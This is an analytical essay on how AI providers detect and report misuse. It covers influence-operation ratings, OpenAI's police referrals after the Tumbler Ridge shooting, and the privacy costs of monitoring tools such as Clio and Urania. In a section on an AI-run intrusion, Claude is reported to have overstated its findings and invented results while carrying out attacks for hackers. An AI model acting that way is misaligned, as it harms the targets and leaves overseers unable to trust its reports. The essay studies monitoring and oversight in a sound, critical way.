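The rise in ratings from June to October does not show that AI propaganda became more powerful. The reports describe different operations, and in February OpenAI had already placed both No Bell and "Trolling Stone", a campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina, at the low end of Category 4.

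A higher category does not always mean a larger audience either. Trolling Stone's Facebook posts typically attracted fewer than ten reactions, but it was placed in Category 4 because regional news sites published some of its articles. Fish Food was in Category 3, although one of its tweets had over 150,000 views and Rybar's main Telegram channel had about 1.4 million subscribers. The scale records the kind of barrier a message has crossed, so it is a poor basis for averages or for treating Category 4 as twice as harmful as Category 2.

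Bot Mutiny reports that, among the 30 covert influence operations OpenAI has exposed in two and a half years, those that get content into real media outlets tend to reach further than those that rely on fake accounts. This is plausible, since outlets already have readers. But if OpenAI measures reach by the Breakout Scale, part of the pattern follows from the scale's definition, because publication in a mainstream outlet qualifies an operation for Category 4.

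The rating also covers the whole operation, not just the model's contribution to it. Dark Clark's operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports for an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI did not see them use its models to create campaign material, although Antoniuk notes that they did use them to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for recordings. Much of what the Social Research Center published was original work by its unwitting staff. The operation might have reached Category 5 even without ChatGPT.

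Those internal reports were nevertheless the best evidence in the case. They discussed wages, hiring and dismissals, so investigators concluded that the Russian group controlled the centre rather than merely watching it. The reports also exposed campaigns that nobody had previously attributed to Russia, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026).

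The operators' status reports needed checking before they could be used as evidence of results. The operators claimed to have emailed schools in Lima from a fake education authority address, telling them to hold events about Ukraine that referred to Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles regard with hostility. OpenAI found matching stories in the Peruvian and Polish press, some of which included a reaction from a Polish member of the European Parliament. Such stories can confirm that a fake circulated. But the operators had also taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, and a claim that appears only in a status report may have been written just to please a superior.

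Nimmo both designed the scale and works as an investigator at OpenAI, so the company's ratings of its own cases deserve some caution. OpenAI has an interest in low ratings, which imply that misuse of its models does little damage, but also in high ratings, which make its investigations look more valuable. Publishing the evidence for each rating helps because outsiders can then dispute the rating. CyberScoop raised a similar concern about the June report, noting that OpenAI is not neutral on data centres because it has been trying to raise money to build them.

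### What reach leaves out

A person can see a message without believing it. Nobody surveyed the audiences of these campaigns before and after, or compared them with similar people who saw nothing. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of AI-assisted foreign campaigns on public opinion as an open question. An official denial is also ambiguous evidence, because it proves that a rumour worried the authorities but may have corrected as many people as the rumour misled.

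Even the audience figures can mislead, because operators inflate some of them. In a case called "High Five", the operation commented heavily on its own five TikTok channels, so OpenAI warned readers to treat the engagement figures with caution. In another case, an X account had 17,000 followers, but someone had opened it under a different name in 2014, used it for three days and left it inactive until 2024. It was probably a stolen account that still had its old followers.

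That account belonged to an operation that also had a more private purpose. OpenAI's *Operation "VAGue Focus"* (2025) describes operators, probably Chinese, who posed as journalists and consultants. They translated offers to pay $2,000 an hour for interviews about American economic policy and to pay for classified documents. OpenAI rated the public posts at the low end of Category 2 and said it had too little evidence to judge the private approaches. One official who accepted such an offer could do more damage than all the posts, but the rating would stay the same because it covers only the posts.

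A harassment campaign can achieve its aim by silencing one person, even if strangers ignore every post. The person behind the Takaichi plan also described a campaign against Jie Lijian, a Chinese dissident, in which operators spread a fake obituary and photographs of a gravestone. Voice of America had reported in 2023 that such material was circulating. The user's reports also mentioned other dissidents who had become less active or given up entirely. OpenAI could not prove or disprove most of these claims.

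Sometimes investigators can confirm the result but not its cause. The same user claimed that operators had provoked Hui Bo, another critic, into arguments on X and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies, leading X to restrict his account. In late November 2025, investigators found that the account was restricted and that many imitations of it appeared in search results. Only X could say whether the complaints had caused the restriction.

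A rating also describes an operation only as it was when someone assessed it. The Burke Institute's website had borrowed the names of well-known scholars, and 34 of the 36 articles that investigators sampled were copies of work published elsewhere. OpenAI considered this setup more significant than the small audience because the operators could have expanded it later. Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* takes much the same view, though its summary credits ChatGPT with building the institute. According to OpenAI's evidence, the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write promotional posts and got most of the website's content elsewhere. If the ban prevented harm, most of that harm would have come later, so measures of past reach would not capture it.

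### When the model carries out the attack

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations and had succeeded in a small number of cases. Claude ran much of the operation through software tools, so Anthropic could see which organisations the hackers had targeted and much of what the tools sent back. In the Date Bait case, OpenAI saw only the fragments of conversations that scammers chose to paste in.

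Claude's own account of the attack was unreliable, however. It often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as login details that did not work. A provider that counted every success Claude reported would have counted too many. Anthropic notified affected organisations, which could check their own systems. Claude's logs would not show what the stolen information was worth or how the hackers later used it.

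### Which cases come to light

A case appears in a company's threat report only if the operator used that company's model, the company noticed the misuse, and its investigators found enough to be worth publishing. Each of these conditions changes the mix of cases that get reported.

Suppose 100 careless operators and 1,000 careful ones misuse a model, and investigators detect 60% of the careless operators and 5% of the careful ones. They would find 60 careless operators and 50 careful ones. Careless operators would then make up 55% of the known cases but only 9% of all cases. A reader who assumed the known cases were typical would wrongly conclude that most people who misuse AI are careless.

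Operators who describe their work to the model are even more prominent, because their cases contain the most detail. OpenAI could write at length about the Takaichi plan and Dark Clark because the operators used ChatGPT as an office assistant. Someone who asks only for a translated paragraph leaves little to investigate, so the company could not tell if that person belonged to an equally large operation.

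This bias can make estimates of harm too high or too low. Status reports probably exaggerate success, since the people who write them want to look effective. Mass posting on social media is easy to find and often fails, whereas a successful private approach may leave no public trace. The published cases could therefore overstate the results of some operations while missing others that did far more damage.

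Some operations also use more than one company's models. The No Bell user asked ChatGPT to write image prompts for Google's Gemini and to alter a picture that Gemini had apparently made. OpenAI (2025) found a link between an operation that Anthropic had exposed and an actor whose accounts OpenAI had previously disrupted under the name "A2Z". This could be a second example of displacement, but the link does not establish that the ban caused the actor to move to Anthropic's models, because the actor may have been using both companies' models all along.

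The number of published cases, like the number of bans, can rise without any change in misuse. OpenAI's investigators have described using AI agents to find suspicious patterns and expand their searches, which may uncover more cases. The count of thirty influence operations in two and a half years is a lower limit on how many have used OpenAI's models, and it cannot be converted into a rate without an estimate of how many went undetected.

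## What happens when providers report users to the police

Most of the operations in the companies' threat reports ended with a ban, which applies only on the provider's own platform. When a provider thinks a user may hurt somebody, it can also make a referral, which means reporting the user to the police on its own initiative. Referrals are its main way to act beyond the platform. The police can visit a home, interview relatives or take away a gun, and they may find evidence that isn't in any chat log. A provider could therefore use referrals to learn more about what its users do and what its safeguards achieve, but only if it reports the right people and finds out what happened next.

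### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated systems flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for content about gun violence. OpenAI banned the account, and its staff debated whether to tell the police. *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap* (Giansante, 2026) reports that some employees saw a potential for real violence and urged the company to alert the Canadian authorities. OpenAI's policy at the time required signs of "credible and imminent planning", and the company concluded that the account did not meet that standard.

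Who made the decision is in dispute. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) reports that the province alleges members of the safety team recommended reporting the user to the police, and that chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders overruled them. The allegation is based on what whistleblowers told the *Wall Street Journal*, and no court has ruled on it.

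The user then opened a second account. Court documents described in NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026) indicate that she used the same device. On 10 February 2026, eight months after the ban, the 18-year-old killed two family members at home and six people at her former school, and then killed herself.

paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reported that OpenAI discovered the second account only after the police had announced the shooter's name. OpenAI then passed the account to the police. A count of bans would have included the June 2025 decision as a success, because OpenAI had found and closed an account that broke its rules. But the user had moved to another OpenAI account, and OpenAI had records of both accounts but had not connected them.

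### OpenAI's revised criteria

Soon after the attack, OpenAI told the Canadian government in an open letter that it had changed its procedures and would now refer such an account, according to Giansante. It also promised a direct point of contact for the Canadian police. In April, Altman apologised to the town for not alerting the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as Turki (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

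OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published on 28 April, describes how a referral now comes about:

1. Automated systems scan what users write and how they behave, and flag possible violations.
2. Trained staff read the flagged material with the surrounding conversation and any pattern over time. They can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case.
3. In a small subset of cases, investigators assess the level of risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult ones.
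4. If the conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", OpenAI notifies the police.

The main wording of the test has barely changed. An earlier public version, described by Gizmodo, allowed a referral when a human reviewer found an imminent threat to other people. The evidence reviewers need seems to have changed more. They used to look for signs of planning, but the April criteria allow them to refer a user who has not mentioned a target, a weapon or a date. This makes sense, since few people describe a whole plan to a chatbot. It also gives reviewers a lot of discretion, and outsiders cannot tell from the published rule which accounts it covers.

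OpenAI's statement that it would refer the Tumbler Ridge account today is hard to evaluate because everyone now knows who owned that account. Any rule loose enough to include it would also have included other accounts from 2025, and most of their owners presumably hurt nobody. OpenAI could apply the new criteria to the accounts it banned for violence that year, where it still has records, and publish how many would now qualify. That count would show whether the new criteria would have added closer to 50 referrals or 50,000.

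### The Canadian response

No Canadian law clearly required OpenAI to report the account. Giansante contrasts this with the duties of banks, which must report suspected money laundering, and of health professionals who believe a patient poses a serious threat. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, met Altman in late February, and they reportedly discussed letting Canadian experts assess flagged conversations and decide which to send to the police. Two local chambers of commerce asked for a ban on AI tools for children under 16, which would not have applied to an 18-year-old.

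In June, Canada's federal government introduced Bill C-34, which would require chatbot companies to act "responsibly" and set up crisis protocols for cases of self-harm, suicide or violence. A crisis protocol could mean anything from displaying a helpline number to calling the police. In The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026), one safety advocate said the bill's effectiveness would depend on such details.

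Political pressure grew again in September after press reports about the attacker's use of ChatGPT. British Columbia sued OpenAI in San Francisco, seeking damages and a court order that would change how the company handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general also asked Ottawa to amend the criminal law (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Prime Minister Mark Carney promised that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, though he may have been referring to the existing bill (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026).

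In December OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the lawsuits. It argued that it had no legal duty to warn the police and that its position differed from that of a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). OpenAI can hold this view and still choose to refer users to the police, but it can tighten or relax a voluntary policy whenever it likes.

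### Two users whom OpenAI did report

AppSo's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese account based largely on the *Palm Beach Post*, describes one referral that led to an arrest. A 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida had typed threats to kill his former girlfriend into ChatGPT. An automated system flagged them, human reviewers examined them, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI, which passed the records to the county sheriff. Detectives compared the chat logs with text messages he had sent the woman and decided the threat was credible. The sheriff's office arrested him on 29 May 2026, about six days after receiving the records.

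He spent two days in custody before being released on $100,000 bail. On 13 August he pleaded guilty to three charges, including stalking and making written threats to kill or injure. The judge gave him eight years' probation, the first two with an ankle monitor, and barred him from contacting the woman or possessing a gun. His lawyer pointed out that he had no criminal record and had not owned a gun.

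The second case, in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, is much less settled. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) relays a BBC story by way of a Kyrgyz news site, so the details deserve some caution. Police arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They alleged that he had spent two months telling ChatGPT how he meant to murder his son, who was eight, and that he also planned violence against the police. OpenAI had told the FBI about him, and the FBI had told Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The authorities held him for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

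The farmer's lawyer says that his client is not guilty and that OpenAI gave investigators only what the farmer typed, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or developing an idea that the model had introduced. OpenAI would have had the replies and could easily have provided them.

The Florida referral produced evidence that a provider normally lacks. The detectives had both the text messages, which OpenAI could not see, and the threats in the chat, which the woman did not know about.

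### What the other choice would have brought

The outcomes in Tumbler Ridge, Florida and Brazil each have more than one explanation. They therefore do not show that a referral would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge attack, or that the two referrals in Florida and Brazil prevented murders.

| | Violence follows | No violence follows |
|---|---|---|
| Provider refers the user | The police did not act, acted too late or could not stop it | The referral prevented violence, or the user would never have acted |
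| Provider does not refer the user | A referral would have prevented it, or the police could not have stopped it anyway | The user never meant to act, gave up, or met some other obstacle |

In the Tumbler Ridge case, the police already knew the attacker. NPR reports that officers had visited her home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it. The plaintiffs argue that a report from OpenAI might have shown the police that they needed to intervene, and a warning about gun violence would surely have meant more to officers who knew about those visits. But the police had already intervened at least once by removing the guns, and the attack still took place, so a report might not have prevented it.

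The chance that a referral would have worked is roughly a product of three others:

chance of prevention = chance that the police connect the report to the right person × chance that they then act × chance that their action stops the attack

If these were 80%, 50% and 40%, a referral would have had a 16% chance of preventing the attack. If they were 95%, 90% and 80%, the chance would have been 68%. These figures are invented, and there is no public evidence for choosing between them. The last factor is especially uncertain because eight months passed between the ban and the attack. A referral might have led to treatment, to a lasting removal of the guns, or only to one more visit.

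Even a 16% chance of saving eight lives would have been an excellent reason to contact the police about this one account, so the uncertainty does not excuse not contacting them. But in June 2025, the reviewers had to apply a rule to many accounts without knowing which owner was dangerous, and a looser rule would have meant more reports about harmless people.

In the Florida case, the evidence that the arrest prevented harm is stronger for the stalking than for the threatened murder. The man had kept calling and texting the woman after she tried to block him, so the arrest probably cut short harm that had already begun. His guilty plea establishes that he made threats and stalked her, but not that he would have killed her. The absence of a gun proves little, since he might have bought one later.

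In the Brazilian case, the harm from the referral is clearer than the benefit. A man lost 54 days of freedom and contact with his son. The referral may have saved a child's life if he was planning a murder, but if he wasn't, it seriously harmed the family it was meant to protect. His release doesn't show whether he was planning one, and a conviction would show only that a court accepted the accusation.

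Researchers could test whether referrals prevent violence by comparing users whom a provider narrowly decided to refer with similar users whom it narrowly decided not to, but they would need many cases. Suppose that 1% of such users would commit violence if nobody intervened, and that a referral halves the risk. On average, one of 200 referred users would commit violence, compared with two of 200 others. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference that small. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect, researchers would need roughly 4,700 people in each group, which would take almost six years at 200 referrals a quarter. The provider would also have to learn about violence by the users it had not referred.

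Publicity makes the comparison even harder. AppSo suggests that people who fear surveillance might stop telling ChatGPT what they are thinking. Some may move to an unmonitored model.

### More than 200 referrals in three months

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had made over 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter, and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Its only evidence for the second claim was links to two news reports. Rijo identifies one as the report on the Brazilian farmer, who denies the accusation. The other is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida, which may or may not be the analyst's. Even if both cases were clear successes, two examples chosen by the company would be weak support for a claim about 200 referrals.

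The total number of police referrals is also hard to interpret. OpenAI now contacts the police more than 200 times a quarter, about half as often as governments ask it for user data. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, including 28 emergency requests, but does not list the company's own referrals to the police. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for child exploitation reports. A reviewer can often recognise abuse material from the file alone, whereas a referral for violence requires a prediction about a person, which helps explain why OpenAI sends far more reports to NCMEC than to the police.

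Readers would need earlier totals before they could judge the October claim. The number of referrals, like the number of bans, can rise while the number of dangerous users stays the same, and it probably did rise when OpenAI changed its threshold after the February attack. The company also has a stronger motive to report borderline cases than it did in 2025, because another unreported attacker would bring more lawsuits and a needless police visit seldom makes the news.

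They would also need the number of accounts reviewed to start discussing how strict the standard for reporting is and how well the automated flags work. If investigators looked closely at 400 accounts and referred 200, they reported half of those they examined, which might suggest a loose standard or very good flags. If they looked at 100,000 to find the same 200, they reported one in 500, which might suggest a strict standard or poor flags.

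What the police find after a referral matters more than the number of referrals. Suppose two companies each make 200 referrals, and the police find weapons, a target or other signs of preparation in 60 of the first company's cases and two of the second's. Both companies could publish the same total and, by choosing carefully, equally persuasive examples. The 60 cases could not be counted as 60 prevented attacks, since some people who prepare for violence never carry it out, but signs of preparation would still be far better evidence than a referral alone.

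The last gap concerns two kinds of error: reporting somebody harmless and failing to report somebody who goes on to attack. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the October post has no breakdown by outcome and no way to check the total independently.

### What the promised safety report would have to contain

In the same post, OpenAI promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. OpenAI says it will explain how the company detects and responds to violence and other dangers, with anonymised examples, "relevant data" and a discussion of how effective the safeguards are. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to any particular figures.

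A report that starts in July 2026 cannot show what the new referral criteria changed, because they were already in force by then. OpenAI would have to add figures for 2025 and early 2026, with the date of each change in the rules.

The company already has a suitable format. In its report on government requests for the second half of 2025, OpenAI listed how many requests it received, how many led it to disclose data and how many accounts were affected. Governments made ten emergency requests in that period, and OpenAI disclosed data in response to one. A similar table for referrals would need rather more columns:

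| Figure | What it would help readers judge |
|---|---|
| Accounts flagged, reviewed by staff, investigated in depth and referred | How selective the process is at each step |
| Referrals in earlier periods, with dates of rule changes | Whether a rise reflects more danger or a lower threshold |
| Referrals by country and receiving agency | Whether reports reach police who can act on them |
| Time from first flag to referral, and from referral to police action | Whether warnings arrive early enough to matter |
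| Cases closed without action, visits, arrests, charges, acquittals and convictions | What the police made of the reports |
| Cases in which police found weapons or other preparation | How often a threat went beyond words |
| Referrals that the police or OpenAI later judged mistaken | The cost to harmless users |
| Known attackers whose accounts OpenAI had flagged but not referred | Missed warnings |
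| Banned users found with another account | How well bans work |

OpenAI can produce some of these figures from its own records, but it depends on the police for outcomes. They may be unable or unwilling to share them, especially when the FBI has forwarded a case to another country. The report should therefore also give the number of referrals with no known outcome. If OpenAI knew the result of 30 referrals out of 200 and all 30 were arrests, the other 170 could still include many mistakes, because police are more likely to tell a company about an arrest than about a wasted visit.

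Missed warnings are the hardest to count. OpenAI found the second Tumbler Ridge account by searching for a name the police had made public. It could run the same search after every serious attack in which the attacker is publicly named, and publish how often it found an account and what it had already done about it. The search would miss attackers who used false details, so the resulting count would be a minimum.

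The October post also announced a measure that may complicate these figures. ChatGPT will be able to end a chat automatically when someone seems fixated on violence, and OpenAI may then temporarily suspend the account (Constantin 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). Ending a chat early may withhold dangerous help, but it also leaves reviewers with less to read when they decide whether to call the police. The report would have to show how many of the ended chats reviewers examined.

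Somebody outside the company would need to check at least a sample of the decisions, including decisions not to refer. OpenAI has so far resisted some forms of outside scrutiny in the Tumbler Ridge case. British Columbia's attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI over deadly Tumbler Ridge mass shooting*). In October, OpenAI also went to court to challenge an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, 2026, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*). There can be legitimate reasons to withhold a user's conversations, but an auditor bound by confidentiality could read them without publishing them.

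## Usage monitoring and its cost in privacy

OpenAI's software has to check the conversations of people who have done nothing wrong to find users the company might refer to the police. Most of these people are asking about ordinary matters such as homework, rashes or tax returns. Closer monitoring would reveal more misuse, but it would also expose more of these private conversations to software and staff. The added exposure depends on how providers flag, link, read and store what people type.

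### From a flag to a stored record

Monitoring starts with automatic flagging, and OpenAI lists several kinds of tool for it. Hash-matching finds copies of known abuse images by comparing files' digital fingerprints. Blocklists catch listed terms. Classifiers, which are programs trained to sort text into categories, and reasoning models can also flag new wording, but they make more mistakes because they have to judge what the text means.

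A single message seldom shows whether someone is misusing a model, so the provider links it with other activity. OpenAI's October 2025 threat report, quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse*, describes a focus on "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions". When OpenAI bans someone, it also tries to close that person's other accounts and block new ones, though it missed the Tumbler Ridge attacker's second account. Linking accounts also reduces privacy, because a provider can recognise a returning banned user only by keeping identifying details from the old account and comparing new accounts with them.

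Human reviewers then look at what the software flagged. At OpenAI they work in secure systems, under confidentiality rules and with limited access to user information. But because they also read the surrounding conversation, one flagged sentence can expose a long and intimate chat. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes similar limits for business customers of its most capable models. Only a small set of approved reviewers can open the stored conversations, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. The log should discourage snooping, but it doesn't limit how much a reviewer with a proper reason can read.

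A review may end in a ban, which the user can appeal, or in a referral to the police. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI may also notify the parent when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. The parent learns only what is needed to support the teenager's safety and cannot read the chat.

According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, the company keeps the text of flagged consumer chats for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. If it keeps both for the maximum time, the scores outlast the text by five years. During those five years, a novelist whose story the software had misjudged would still have a bad score on file, and nobody could reread the story to correct it.

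### Studying groups instead of individuals

A provider can learn a good deal about how people use its model without having staff read their chats. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic's analysis tool does this:

1. Claude summarises each conversation, for example by stating what task the user wanted help with, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts the summaries into lists of numbers, with similar meanings close together, and groups the neighbours.
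3. Clio drops any group with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The second condition stops one busy user from forming a group alone.
4. Claude writes a title and description for each remaining group, and an automated check removes any that contain private information.
5. Analysts see the groups, arranged from broad subjects to narrow ones, but never the conversations.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations whose topics they knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Real chats are probably messier than generated ones. A tool that reliably separates homework from programming may also still be unable to detect a rare crime.

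To check privacy, the researchers audited a run on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final groups. If leaks affect conversations independently, the rule of three implies that this result is still compatible with a leak rate as high as 0.06%, or 600 leaks in a run of a million conversations.

Dropping small groups protects privacy but also removes rare behaviour. Suppose the minimum is 50 conversations, and 40 conversations in a sample of a million are about the same unusual poison. Analysts would never see that group, although it might be the one they most needed. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio does not help find a single case of extreme misuse.

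When Anthropic uses Clio for safety work, it leaves out the minimum group sizes and final privacy check of the research version, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results back to accounts. In one such run, Anthropic found many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another run revealed accounts reselling access to Claude. In both cases, staff reviewed conversations by hand before any ban, so these users did not have the privacy that the research version provides.

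Clio can also reveal mistakes in other monitoring tools. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude rate how concerning each conversation was and compared the ratings with the flags from Anthropic's safety classifiers. Across groups of conversations, the two broadly agreed, with a correlation of 0.71. But the classifiers had wrongly flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters and requests for help with CVs, perhaps because CVs contain so much personal information. They had also missed many sexually explicit translations. The comparison treats Claude's ratings as correct, so it would not reveal errors that Claude and the classifiers shared.

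### Outside researchers and a disputed audit

Anthropic has since renamed the tool Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use its results. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Each team studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The teams wrote questions, Claude answered them for every conversation, and the teams received the resulting categories and percentages.

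Because nobody reads the conversations, a badly worded question can produce false results that are hard to catch. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude to name a problem in each conversation and don't let it answer "none", it will find one every time. The instructions for describing groups also favour clear statements of harm, which can make ordinary behaviour look worse than it is. Estimates of misuse based on the resulting percentages could easily be too high.

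Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from the groups it planned to publish. They identified nobody, but they linked one group to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies.

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) dispute how much the audit proves in *CLIOPATRA*. They built their own copy of Clio and filled it with public chats and invented medical ones. They then tested whether an outsider who knew a patient's age, gender and one symptom could learn the patient's disease by adding specially written conversations to the data. With Claude models running the system and 1,000 public chats in it, their strongest attack found the disease in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts alone.

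Larger datasets gave more protection. In a version of the attack that started with five known symptoms and made a guess only when confidence was high, the share of patients exposed fell from 26% with 1,000 chats to 2% with 100,000. Even with 100,000 chats, the attack still produced correct guesses about two of the 100 invented patients.

Anthropic considers such an attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward, because the company announces a study's dates only afterwards and samples randomly from a huge volume of traffic. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone the researcher knows, might learn the study's details in advance. They also think an audit should assume a stronger attacker than the most likely one.

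Anthropic seems right about the danger to any particular person. If a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, the target's own chat would usually be missing from the data, and no attack could extract it. Still, the experiment shows that Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, which they sometimes fail to do. (Kairouz also helped develop a rival system at Google that does not rely on this.)

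### Differential privacy

The rival system uses differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the published results can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, *x* and *x′*, that are identical except that one contains an extra conversation. A randomised procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible results *E*,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

Whatever the analysts publish would have been almost as likely without your conversation. The parameter ε (epsilon) limits how much the likelihood can differ, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. If δ is zero and ε is 0.04, including your conversation can make a result at most about 4% more likely. If ε is 1, it can make a result up to 2.7 times as likely, and if ε is 10, up to about 22,000 times as likely, which is very little protection.

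The usual way to meet the limit is to add random noise to each count. If 137 conversations mention tenancy law, the analyst might see 134 or 141, and nobody could tell from the count whether yours was among them.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) applies this to chat summaries. Its system adds noise when it groups conversations and when it counts the conversations in each group. A model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list, and the system adds noise to the keyword counts. A second model writes each group's description from the most common keywords, without seeing the conversations.

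The protection cost a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues compared Urania's topics with those from a simplified Clio without formal guarantees:

| Setting | ε for forming groups | ε for keywords | Share of topics preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy limit | None | None | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 5 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 8 | 4 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 4 | 2 | 27% |
| High privacy | 2 | 1 | 8% |

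The number of groups fell from about 3,700 at the loosest private setting to 300 at the strictest. Liu and colleagues suspect that some types of conversation disappear altogether, but they could not tell which. An AI judge often preferred the private summaries, so a reader might find the results clear and not notice how many topics were missing.

Urania's guarantee also covers single conversations rather than whole users, so it weakens in proportion to the number of conversations a person contributes. At an ε of 0.04 per conversation, someone with 100 conversations in the data has a combined ε of 4, which means that including their conversations could make a given result up to 55 times more likely.

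Google has since used Urania to study 2.1 million Gemini conversations in which people made or edited images (Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026, *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*). Nobody looked at a picture or an individual prompt, and the whole study kept to an ε of at most 0.04. It still produced roughly 800 groups, so strict privacy can leave analysts with more than the 2025 test suggested. But the researchers chose five broad kinds of ordinary use, such as marketing and education, and dropped groups with fewer than 50 conversations, so we can infer little from the study about finding rare misuse.

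*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes a system that hides conversations even from the provider. It analyses transcripts from Google's Recorder app, for users who have agreed to share data. The phone encrypts each transcript, and only approved software running inside sealed hardware can decrypt it. A model in the hardware sorts the transcripts into topics, and Google receives only noisy totals. This version protects whole users, with an ε of 1 in the published example. Even a question designed to single out one person would not reveal them, so a provider could not use the results to find someone planning an attack.

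### Looking for one person in a million

Finding a user who is planning violence requires monitoring individuals, and because such users are rare, monitoring produces many false positives. If a provider had 1.2 billion weekly users and one in a million were planning violence, there would be 1,200 planners. Even an excellent detector that caught 99% of them and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of everyone else would flag 1,188 planners and about 1.2 million other people, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

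Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A planner is 990 times as likely to be flagged as anyone else (99% divided by 0.1%). Before a flag, the odds that someone is a planner are about one to a million. A flag multiplies those odds by 990, raising them to roughly one to 1,000.

Further screening helps a great deal. Suppose a second automated check keeps 95% of the planners and 1% of the others, and human reviewers then keep 90% of the planners and 2% of the others:

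| Stage | Planners left | Other people left | Share who are planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,200 | 1.2 billion | 1 in 1 million |
| First detector | 1,188 | 1.2 million | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Second automated check | 1,129 | 12,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Human review | 1,016 | 240 | About 4 in 5 |

To get the results in the last row, reviewers must read the conversations of about 13,100 people a week, 12,000 of whom are planning no harm. At ten minutes per person, this would take about 55 full-time reviewers, compared with about 5,000 without the second check. The process would still miss 184 planners and report 240 harmless people every week.

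Even these results are optimistic, because the example assumes that the two automated checks make unrelated mistakes. Both could easily flag a thriller writer's murder scene. If the second check kept 20% of the harmless people instead of 1%, reviewers would read the chats of about 241,000 people a week, and only one in 214 of them would be a planner.

OpenAI's figure of more than 200 referrals in three months is roughly 16 a week, far below the 1,256 in this example. Real planners may be much rarer than one in a million, OpenAI may apply a stricter standard, or its systems may miss most real planners.

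### What different arrangements hide

Reviewers can read only what the provider has kept and can decrypt. The main arrangements differ widely in both respects:

| Arrangement | What happens to the text | What it hides from the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Claude consumer chats | Users can delete chats, which leave Anthropic's systems within 30 days; flagged text may stay for up to two years | Very little until deletion |
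| Anthropic's most capable models, for most business customers | Stored for 30 days, longer if flagged or if the law requires | Patterns that take more than a month to appear |
| Zero data retention | Not stored after the answer, with exceptions such as flagged text | Most links between one request and another |
| Logs held by the customer | Stored by the customer under its own encryption keys | The stored text, though the provider's software can search it |
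| Encrypted processing in sealed hardware | Readable only inside the hardware | The text, even while the model is answering |

If users allow Anthropic to train models on their chats, it may also keep a version without identifying details for up to five years.

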